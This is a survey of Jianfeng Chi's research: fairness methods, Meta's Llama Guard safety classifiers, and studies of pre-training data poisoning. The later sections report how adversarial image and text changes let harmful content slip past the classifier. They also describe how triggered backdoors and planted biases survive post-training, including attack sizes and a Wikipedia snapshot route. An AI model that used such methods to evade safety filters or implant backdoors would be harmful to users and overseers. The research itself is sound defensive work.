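# Jianfeng Chi: career and research, from machine learning fairness to language model safety

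## Career outline and doctoral research on fairness and privacy

Jianfeng Chi is a machine learning researcher who works on the fairness and safety of AI systems. They earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Virginia with a dissertation titled *Towards Understanding and Practices of Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 July 2022. They had joined Meta by 2023, and their GitHub profile listed them as a research scientist there in June 2024. They have since left, most likely for OpenAI. The 31 August 2026 version of *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists an OpenAI email address for Chi and notes that they did their work on it at Meta.

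The doctoral papers mostly concern models that predict a number or a category for a person. The papers from Meta mostly concern language models, which developers build in two stages. In pre-training, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly taken from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations or on people's preferences between answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests in post-training, but only imperfectly, so many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a user's prompt or an assistant's response as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which Chi worked on at Meta, is a family of such classifiers.

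Yuan Tian and Han Zhao co-wrote all four of Chi's doctoral papers on fairness and information hiding described below. Tian, a computer scientist then at Virginia, was very probably also Chi's supervisor, since the university's dissertation record lists Tian beneath Chi, though it doesn't state a role. Zhao was at Carnegie Mellon University when the collaboration began and later moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. There is little evidence of how the three divided the work. Zhao and Chi share an equal-contribution note on the earliest paper, and both are corresponding authors on the main one. The main paper starts from the shortcomings of a theoretical analysis of unequal accuracy in classification that Zhao published in 2019 with Geoffrey Gordon of Carnegie Mellon.

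### Group fairness and accuracy disparity

Group fairness requires a model to treat defined groups of people alike on some stated measure. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, and accuracy parity requires equal prediction error. These requirements can conflict. If one group repays its loans more often than another, a perfect predictor of repayment violates demographic parity while satisfying the other two.

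Accuracy disparity is the difference in a model's prediction error between two groups. In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, Chi, Tian, Gordon and Zhao (2021) studied it for regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a medical bill. They measure error as the average squared difference between the true value and the prediction, and they call the absolute difference between the two groups' errors the error gap. The learning algorithm has access to each person's group during training, but the finished model does not receive it as an input.

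A hypothetical model predicts yearly medical costs in thousands of dollars. On four people in group 0 it misses by 2, 0, 2 and 0, for a mean squared error of 2. On four people in group 1 it misses by 3, 3, 1 and 1, for an error of 5. The error gap is 3. A rival model has an error of 3 on both groups. If group 0 makes up nine tenths of the population, the first model's overall error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, against 3 for the rival, so ordinary training, which minimises overall error, would select the unequal model. If the groups are the same size, the errors are 3.5 and 3, and training would select the rival. A third model with an error of 5 on both groups would satisfy accuracy parity despite being less accurate than the rival for everyone, so the error gap means little without the overall accuracy.

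### The bound on the error gap

The central theorem puts a ceiling on the error gap. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value that either outcomes or predictions can take. The theorem then reads:

$$|\mathrm{Err}_0 - \mathrm{Err}_1| \le 8M^2\, d_{TV}(Y_0, Y_1) + 3M \min_{a \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Y_a}\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid y, A=0] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid y, A=1]\big|$$

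The first term contains the total variation distance between the outcomes of the two groups, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any one event. This distance depends only on the data, while the second term also depends on the model. The second term measures the difference between the two groups' average predictions among people with the same true outcome, averaged over the outcomes of whichever group gives the smaller figure. If a model predicted $20,000 for men and $15,000 for women whose bills all came to $18,000, the second term would be large.

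The theorem's upper bound on the error gap is numerically very loose. In Adult, a standard set of US census records, about 31% of one gender and 11% of the other earned above $50,000, based on the counts that Chi and colleagues give. The total variation distance is therefore about 0.2, and with $M = 1$ the bound's first term alone is about 1.6, although two mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot differ by more than 1. One of the paper's comparison methods leaves an actual gap of about 0.07 on the same data. The theorem is useful because it shows where a gap can come from and which part of it a designer can try to reduce.

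Strictly, it also needs a correction. Suppose that everyone's true outcome is 0, and that the model predicts +1 for half of group 0, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all of group 1. The two groups have the same outcomes and the same average prediction, so both terms are zero, yet their errors are 1 and 0. The mistake in the proof is replacing a difference in average squared predictions with $M$ times a difference in average predictions. Comparing the whole distribution of predictions at each outcome, instead of only its average, fixes this. The algorithms below are designed to match whole distributions anyway, so the flaw has little effect on the method.

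A companion result gives a lower bound on the errors. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the two groups' true outcomes are a distance $W_Y$ apart and the model's predictions for them are a smaller distance $W_{\hat{Y}}$ apart, the two groups' errors must sum to at least $\frac{1}{2}(W_Y - W_{\hat{Y}})^2$. In the medical example, if true costs differ by 4 and a rule requires the same distribution of predictions for both groups, the errors must sum to at least 8. Demographic parity therefore limits accuracy wherever the groups' true outcomes differ.

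### Why matching the inputs may not help

Transforming the data until the two groups look the same to the model, and then training as usual, may not solve the problem. Zhao and Gordon's earlier bound for classification seems to support this approach, because one of its three terms is the distance between the groups' overall input distributions. The other two terms are the noise within each group and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. Chi and colleagues point out that reducing the first term can increase the other two. For example, a transformation that makes the distributions match may make low-cost patients in one group indistinguishable from high-cost patients in the other, so that no single predictor can be right about both.

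Conditioning on the true outcome avoids this, because features need to match across the two groups only among people with the same $y$. Classification requires one comparison for each category, but in regression $y$ can take infinitely many values, most of which occur in the data once or never. Chi and colleagues therefore match the joint distribution of features and outcomes across the two groups, and offer two ways to do it.

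Both algorithms train two neural networks against each other. An encoder turns each person's data $X$ into features $Z$, from which a predictor estimates $Y$. A discriminator uses $Z$ and the true $Y$ to predict the person's group. In the first algorithm, CENet, the discriminator is trained to minimise its cross-entropy, a standard classification loss used here in place of total variation distance, while the encoder is trained to keep that loss high and the prediction error low. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial term relative to the prediction error. $Y$ alone can still reveal something about the group, for instance if most high earners in the data are men, but at the ideal end point $Z$ adds no further information about it.

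The second algorithm, WassersteinNet, replaces the classifying discriminator with one that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups. This distance changes smoothly as the networks change, which makes training easier. Chi and colleagues state that minimising it makes the features independent of group at every outcome, but this can fail when the groups' outcomes differ. For example, one group might have outcomes 0 and 1 and the other 1 and 2. If the encoder gives the lower half of each group the code 0 and the upper half the code 1, the distance is as small as it can get, but people from different groups with the same outcome of 1 receive different codes.

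In practice the algorithm with the weaker guarantee did better. The experiments covered five datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | White, non-white |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Communities at least 80% white, others |
| Law School | 1,823 | Undergraduate grades | Gender |
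| Medical Insurance | 364, after sampling | Medical charges | Gender |

The first two are yes-or-no tasks, which Chi and his co-authors treated as regression. They compared their algorithms with two earlier methods for fair regression and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Across the algorithms' settings, theirs gave the best trade-off between error gap and predictive power on every dataset except Law School, where the gap closed only with a heavy loss of predictive power. WassersteinNet was the more reliable of their two algorithms. CENet sometimes failed to reduce the gap on Adult, Crime and Insurance, and it could also greatly reduce accuracy on Adult and Crime, which they attribute to unstable training. The Insurance result is weakly supported, because they cut the simulated data to 33 men and 331 women to mimic an imbalanced sample, leaving roughly ten men in each test set.

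Overall accuracy generally fell as $\lambda$ rose, and the results varied more from run to run. The comparison methods also lost accuracy. Bounded group loss, which caps the error allowed on any group, cut the gap on the crime data from 0.0238 to 0.0189 under its tightest setting. But $R^2$, the share of variation the model explains, fell from 0.54 to 0.39.

### Hiding attributes, fair text classification and long-run parity

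The contest between encoder and discriminator has an older use in privacy. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019), Zhao, Chi, Tian and Gordon considered a person who shares data for one purpose, such as advertising based on past purchases, but does not want anyone to infer their age from it. Deleting the age column is not enough, because other columns correlate with it. The authors proved a minimum error for any attacker who sees only the processed data, based on how uncertain the attribute remains given that data. For an evenly split attribute about which the data reveal nothing, this bound guarantees an error rate of only about 19% or more, although the true rate is 50%. They also proved that when the target outcome is distributed differently in the two groups, completely hiding group membership makes some error on the intended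 task unavoidable. In tests on the Adult dataset and on more than 20,000 face images from the UTKFace dataset, adversarial methods gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy. Differential privacy, which has the different purpose of masking whether any one person is in the data and does so by adding random noise, either lost much more accuracy or hid too little.

In online moderation, a text classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments about one group silences its members. In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (2022), Chi, the first author, and five colleagues aimed for equalized odds without a discriminator. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Their method combines two such objectives: one pulls together texts with the same label, and the other pushes apart different texts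 that share both label and group, so that the groups mix within each label. They tested it on toxic comment detection, with mentions of Black identity as the sensitive attribute, and on short biographies labelled by occupation, with gender as the attribute. Putting more weight on the second objective narrowed the gap between groups but lowered classification performance. The better version trains the encoder first and the classifier afterwards. On the biographies, it roughly tied with the earlier iterative null-space projection. On toxic comments, each was ahead in a different range of performance, and adversarial training did worse than both.

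Predictions often have later effects, as when a recommender system's choices shape what its users do next. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the question of fairness to sequences of decisions. Chi is again the first of six authors, and Zhao is the last. Return parity requires that two groups receive about the same total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. With only one time step, it reduces to accuracy parity. Exact parity is sometimes impossible. For example, no policy can achieve it if one group starts in a rewarding state, the other starts in an unrewarding one, and no action leads out of either. Otherwise, the theory bounds the gap by three quantities: how far the groups' rewards differ, how far the policies applied to them differ, and how differently the groups spend their time across states. The algorithms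 assume that rewards are roughly the same for both groups, use a shared policy, and try to reduce the third quantity. At each alignment step, they adjust only the features of the group with the higher return, to do less harm to the other group. In simulations built from film and book ratings, more frequent alignment narrowed the disparity but lowered overall returns.

The other half of Chi's dissertation concerns privacy policies, which set out how companies use, share and protect people's data. Chi develops language-processing techniques and benchmarks for automatically extracting information from these policies. This work includes PolicyQA, a set of questions with answers in the text of privacy policies, and PLUE, a collection of language tasks on English-language policies. Chi suggests that the same techniques could extend to other legal documents, including those that set out ethical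 principles for AI.

### FFB: how well fairness methods hold up

At Meta, Chi returned to fairness research, this time to test other people's methods. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built a common benchmark for methods that enforce group fairness during training. They did so because published results were inconsistent. Reported accuracy on the Adult dataset alone differed by as much as 17 percentage points between papers, partly because researchers had cleaned and split the data in different ways. The team ran 45,079 experiments under the same conditions. Xiaotian Han, the first of the seven authors, did the work as an intern at Meta; Chi is second and Zhao is fifth.

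Several standard datasets were poor tests of fairness. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, a model with no fairness method showed an equalized-odds gap between men and women of 14.45 points, with a standard deviation of 11.55 over ten runs. With that much noise, a new method can appear to remove a bias that barely existed. The Adult dataset was a much better test, with a demographic-parity gap by gender of 16.67 points and a standard deviation of 0.69.

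Most of the methods let the user control the trade-off between accuracy and fairness with one setting. HSIC, until then not a popular baseline, performed best overall, though it did less well on images. It penalises a general statistical measure of dependence between predictions and group, and needs no adversary. Adversarial debiasing gave results with no consistent pattern, and Han and colleagues found it hard to control. That fits the trouble with CENet two years earlier, but LAFTR, which also trains against an adversary, had the steadiest fairness scores during training, so instability does not seem to affect every adversarial method. For nearly all the methods on tables and images, fairness varied more than accuracy during training, so a fairness score can depend considerably on when training stops. The benchmark covers only yes-or-no predictions and does not include CENet or WassersteinNet.

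## Llama Guard: safety classifiers at Meta, 2023 to 2025

Chi's earlier work on toxic comments dealt with what people write to one another. With chatbots, developers have to check both the user's request and the assistant's answer. The tools available in 2023, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, were built to moderate online content. Each applied a fixed policy, did not distinguish between users and assistants, and ran only on its owner's servers, so developers could not retrain it. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, which anyone could download and adapt. Chi is the third of eleven authors on the paper that describes it (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023).

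### How the original classifier works

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. Because the verdict comes first, developers can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and choose how high it must be before they block a message.

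Users mostly ask for information that assistants supply, and a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks the safe question of how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. Llama Guard uses one model to classify both user prompts and assistant responses, changing only the wording of the instruction.

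The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A developer can edit the list in the input without retraining the model. To make this possible, Inan and colleagues removed some categories from the list in many training examples. When they removed every category that a text violated, they also changed its label to "safe", so the model learned to judge text only by the categories listed in the input. They also shuffled the numbering to keep the model from memorising it.

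The prompts came from Anthropic's data on human preferences about harmlessness. Researchers at Meta kept only the first user message of each conversation and generated new replies with an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, specialists in provoking unsafe behaviour, labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. Three quarters of the pairs went to training and the rest to testing. Only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm, which leaves about 22 for testing, so the score for that category is imprecise.

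Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually increases precision and lowers recall. The main results therefore use the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds, where a perfect classifier scores 1:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
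|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, from real chatbot use | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's own test set, because the examples came from the same collection as its training data and followed the same policy. On the two public sets, its lead was small or absent. Adding two to four examples per category to the input raised its score on OpenAI's set to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own tool. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, compared with 86% for Llama Guard, but GPT-4's precision was lower, at 0.72 against 0.88.

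Fine-tuning on a new policy also worked well. Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data performed about as well as plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it. Swapping the categories in the input was less dependable, at least for some users. Chi's activity page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes a user's thread about poor outputs from Llama Guard 2 with custom categories.

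### Llama Guard 3 and the cost of filtering

Meta released Llama Guard 2 in 2024. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built it on Llama 3 8B and aligned its categories with those of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Chi and co-authors also used Llama Guard 2 to grade their poisoning experiments. Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024 as part of the Llama 3 release. It covers 13 MLCommons hazards plus the abuse of code interpreters, and works in several languages.

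*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori, Dubey and several hundred others, lists Chi as a core contributor, a term for people who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration. The list does not specify what each person did. In the paper, Llama Guard 3 is one layer of a system, added to the assistant's own safety training. Across Meta's internal benchmarks, adding the classifier cut unsafe responses by an average of 65%.

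Filtering also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In English, checking prompts cut the largest Llama 3 model's rate of unsafe responses by 76% but raised its rate of false refusals by 95%. Checking responses instead cut unsafe responses by 75% and raised false refusals by only 25%. Doing both cut unsafe responses by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. A prompt filter blocks a borderline question even when the assistant would have answered it safely, whereas a response filter lets the assistant answer first. In the seven other languages tested, response filtering cut unsafe responses by 34% to 60% and raised false refusals by 4% to 14%.

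### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, extended the approach to questions about images, which a text classifier cannot judge. Chi is the first of the paper's ten authors and one of its four named core contributors. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that takes text and images as input. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* model card describes the result as, to the company's knowledge, the first safety classifier for conversations about images. The classifier judges either a prompt with its image or the assistant's written response, and uses the same four-part input as the original Llama Guard.

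People wrote the prompts and paired them with images. Meta's in-house Llama models then generated harmless responses and, when prompted with jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safety training), harmful ones. Either people or the largest Llama 3.1 model labelled each example. The data also included text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training set, with dummy images attached. The final training data held 22,500 examples for judging prompts and 40,034 for judging responses. The paper does not state how many labels came from people.

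The policy needed one new rule for images. If a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks who it is, any attempt by the assistant to identify the person counts as a privacy violation, even if the answer is wrong.

The main results also report F1 and the false positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags as unsafe.

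| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4o | Prompts | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompts | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Responses | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | Responses | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o mini | Responses | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

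The test set was again Meta's own, and the two OpenAI models were given only a description of the policy. They also sometimes refused to classify an example. Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which may have inflated those models' false positive rates.

Performance on responses varied considerably between the 13 hazard categories:

| Category | What the classifier should flag | F1 |
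|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Help with or endorsement of violence against people or animals | 0.839 |
| Non-violent crimes | The same for fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking and similar | 0.917 |
| Sex-related crimes | The same for trafficking, assault, harassment and prostitution | 0.797 |
| Child sexual exploitation | Descriptions or encouragement of child sexual abuse | 0.698 |
| Defamation | False claims likely to harm a living person's reputation | 0.967 |
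| Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or false reassurance about dangers | 0.764 |
| Privacy | Sensitive, non-public personal information | 0.847 |
| Intellectual property | Possible violations of someone else's rights | 0.849 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | 0.995 |
| Hate | Text that demeans people for traits such as race or religion | 0.894 |
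| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement of suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | 0.911 |
| Sexual content | Erotica | 0.947 |
| Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote | 0.957 |

### Why responses were easier to judge

Llama Guard 3 Vision detected 92% of unsafe responses but only 62% of unsafe prompts, and raised fewer false alarms on responses than on prompts. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity in the prompts, which the assistant's response usually resolves. For example, if a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, the request may be harmless or harmful depending on which object they mean.

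The explanation is plausible, and the Llama 3 developers had also found that both people and models had much more trouble labeling prompts than responses. But the experiment does not isolate ambiguity as the cause. The classifier had almost twice as many training examples for responses as for prompts, and GPT-4o's F1 was nearly the same on both tasks. On a separate set of 100 harmful conversations without images, the classifier did worse on responses, missing 16% of them compared with 4% of the prompts.

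### Rare harms and false alarms

The effect of a 1.6% false positive rate depends on how common harmful content is. The paper's figures imply that about 30% of its test responses were unsafe, probably far more than in ordinary use. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and 100 of them contain a harmful response. With the recall and false positive rate reported for responses, the classifier would block about 92 of the harmful conversations and about 1,598 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 96% in the paper's test to about 5%, with about 17 harmless conversations blocked for every harmful one.

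### Robustness to attack

Chi and colleagues also tested how easily someone with full access to the classifier could fool it. Small alterations to the images raised the share of harmful prompts that passed as safe from 21% to 70%. The same alterations had less effect when the classifier judged responses. They raised the share of harmful responses that passed as safe from 6% to 22%, and unlimited changes to the image raised it only to 27%.

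Attacks through text followed a similar pattern. Adding text to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful prompts the classifier missed from 4% to 72%, and the share of harmful responses it missed from 16% to 30%. When the text was added to the assistant's response instead, the classifier missed 75% of harmful responses, but an attacker would first have to make the assistant write that text. Each test used only 100 conversations. The paper recommends checking both prompts and responses, and does not present the classifier as secure against a determined attacker.

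### A version for phones, and Llama Guard 4

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024), which appeared ten days after the vision paper, describes a classifier small enough to run on a phone. Chi is eighth of twenty authors. The team removed a quarter of the layers from a model with about a billion parameters, stored most of its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and trained it to imitate a larger Llama Guard. Because the classifier only needs to output "safe", "unsafe", category numbers and a few symbols, they also cut its output layer from about 128,000 tokens, or word pieces, to 20, which saved about 131 megabytes.

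The compressed model takes up 440 megabytes, about a seventh the size of the uncompressed version, Llama Guard 3-1B. In English it did slightly better than that version, with an F1 of 0.904 against 0.899 and a false positive rate of 8.4% against 9.0%. Fedorov and colleagues write that its F1 was equal or higher in five of eight other languages, but their table shows this for only four. Its false positive rate was the same or higher in all eight, and in French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. The full 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 remained more accurate, with an English F1 of 0.939.

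Llama Guard 4 replaced the separate text and vision classifiers with a single 12-billion-parameter model. It was released on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. Meta trained it on the data from the two earlier classifiers, plus multilingual examples and prompts with several images. The model card lists no individual authors, so there is no evidence that Chi worked on it.

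According to the copy of the model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, the new model caught 41% of unsafe responses in conversations with one image, 10 points more than Llama Guard 3 Vision. The older model's recall on this test was therefore about 31%, compared with 92% in its own paper. The card's scores give every hazard category equal weight, but this probably explains little of the drop, since an equal-weight average of the category F1 scores in the 2024 paper is still 0.88. The newer test was probably much harder. Both tests were internal to Meta, so outsiders cannot check which is closer to real use.

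### Comparisons with newer classifiers

*Opir* (2026) credits Llama Guard with pioneering the method behind most current safety classifiers, and NVIDIA built its first Aegis classifiers by fine-tuning Llama Guard. Newer models have overtaken it on most public benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from teams presenting rival classifiers, but their results consistently show that Llama Guard rarely flags harmless text and misses a lot of harmful text.

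*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen classifiers under the same conditions. On inputs without adversarial disguise, Llama Guard 3-8B wrongly flagged 2% of safe inputs and missed 43% of unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 7% and missed 38%. On harmful responses, *RealGuard* (2026) reports recall of 54% for Llama Guard 3-8B and 53% for Llama Guard 4, against 72% for WildGuard, an open classifier from 2024. The gap is smaller in *SentGuard* (2026), which reports average F1 scores over five benchmarks of 0.82 for Llama Guard 3-8B, 0.81 for Llama Guard 4, and 0.89 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B. Llama Guard 4 was slightly behind its predecessor on these text benchmarks, although Meta's card describes it as matching or exceeding that model overall.

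Some of the newer classifiers' advantage comes with more overrefusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 correctly passed 95% and 93% of such requests, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did substantially worse. But on benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe text, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for WildGuard.

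Differences in policy probably also account for part of the gap. Each benchmark defines harm in its own way, and a classifier that follows Meta's categories loses points wherever the definitions differ. OpenAI's and Google's tools had the same disadvantage in the original paper's comparison, which used Meta's test set. Newer classifiers may also score higher partly because their training data included the test prompts or similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 85% on the full test set but only 34% on new prompts that did not come from public datasets.

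Training data is another likely factor. *TRACE* (2026) compares the original Llama Guard's 13,997 training examples with about 515,000 for a 2025 NVIDIA classifier and 1.9 million for PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier. For images, *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports an F1 of about 0.73 for Llama Guard 3 Vision and 0.80 for Llama Guard 4, compared with 0.93 for its own model. But that benchmark tests how well a classifier judges a model's written reasoning, and Meta did not design either Llama Guard model for that task.

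Meta's developers had warned of several weaknesses. Inan and colleagues did not claim that their training data fully covered even their own policy, and they did not guarantee adequate performance outside English. Chi and colleagues optimised the vision model for English and one image at a time, and recommended other Llama Guard models for text alone. They also cautioned that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts that the classifier lacks. Yet defamation and elections were among the categories it classified best, perhaps because few test cases depended on such facts.

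## Poisoned training data and recovery from unsafe text, 2024

In the autumn of 2024, Chi co-wrote two papers about the assistant model itself, rather than a system that works alongside it, like Llama Guard. One is about harmful behaviour that an outsider could plant before the developer starts safety training. The other describes how to train a model to abandon an unsafe answer partway through. Yiming Zhang, then affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and Meta, is the first author of both.

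### Planting behaviour before pre-training

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. Pre-training data is an obvious target because it contains too much web text for anyone to check by hand. Earlier researchers had shown that outsiders could get altered text into such datasets, and that poisoned post-training data could corrupt a model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether text planted before pre-training still affects the model after post-training. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich shares first authorship with Zhang, and Chi is fourth of eight authors.

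They assume an attacker who can add documents to the pre-training data but cannot choose where in the data those documents appear. The attacker does not know the model's design and cannot influence post-training.

The team used the code for OLMo, an open language model, to train models from scratch with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

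They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three were backdoors, which appear only when a particular string, the trigger, is in the input. The fourth needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the topic. Planted text made up 0.1% of the training data:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
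| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private instructions | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. The team compared the prompt-repeating backdoor with a handwritten request designed to extract a clean model's prompt. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the request did in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. To test for bias, the team used 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the planted answer on questions held out from training.

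They then reduced the amount of planted text for the gibberish backdoor only. The backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens and 0.001% is 1 million, roughly the length of ten novels.

### Why the attack on safety training failed

The third backdoor was meant to switch off the model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent evidence that it made the models less safe, and concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten it. Earlier in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training failed to remove their backdoors. But they had installed these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, which gives an attacker much more control.

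The negative result is weaker than it looks. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour drastically, often making their responses incoherent, and an incoherent answer to a harmful request does not count as unsafe. The researchers suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour. A stronger model might behave differently. They also measured the backdoor's success only after post-training had begun, so the experiment cannot show whether safety training removed the backdoor or the model never properly learned it.

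### How much text an attacker could plant

Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia to argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of the site, so edits made just before a snapshot can be preserved even if editors soon reverse them. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's senior authors, and others had earlier estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the OLMo data at 4.3%. Multiplying the two gives 0.28%, which they report as 0.27%, nearly three times the amount they needed.

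The 4.3% is probably a mistake. The documentation for Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, lists Wikipedia at about 4.3 billion tokens out of roughly 3 trillion, or about 0.14%. At that share, the attacker could reach only about 0.009% of the data, which is well below 0.1% but still above the level at which the gibberish backdoor persisted.

Besides Wikipedia, attackers could use comments on public web pages to poison training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, then applied the text extraction and quality filters that developers use. They estimate that planted comments could reach the final training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages. Their estimate covers one set of filters and does not account for every website's defences against automated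 posting.

Graf and colleagues also found that planted preferences faded more in larger models. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model of 1.3 billion parameters favoured the planted choice in 71.5% of comparisons after pre-training, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54% and 51%. More of the effect remained after fine-tuning in a model of 65 million parameters, at 64% against 56.5%. These results make it less certain that planted preferences would survive in a large commercial model, but they do not directly contradict the 2024 study, because Graf and colleagues used different post-training and their models were smaller than the largest in that study.

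Zhang and colleagues acknowledge short training as their main limitation. Using the same 100 billion tokens for every model also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The smallest model was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14, so the larger models were less fully trained. The researchers suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to measure how well such behaviours persist at full scale.

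### Number of documents or share of the data

Every dataset in the 2024 study was the same size, so its results can't separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from that of their share of the data. The distinction matters for large models because an attacker would have to plant more tokens as the dataset grows only if the attack depends on their share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They reproduced the gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number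 of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The two studies' results are fairly consistent. At the average length that Souly and colleagues reported in 2025, 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and 100 contain 168,000. In the 2024 experiments, the gibberish backdoor clearly persisted with 1 million tokens but not with 100,000. The comparison is only approximate, because the planted documents differed and Souly's team measured success before post-training. They did not test whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive realistic post-training. A different backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pre-training on clean text.

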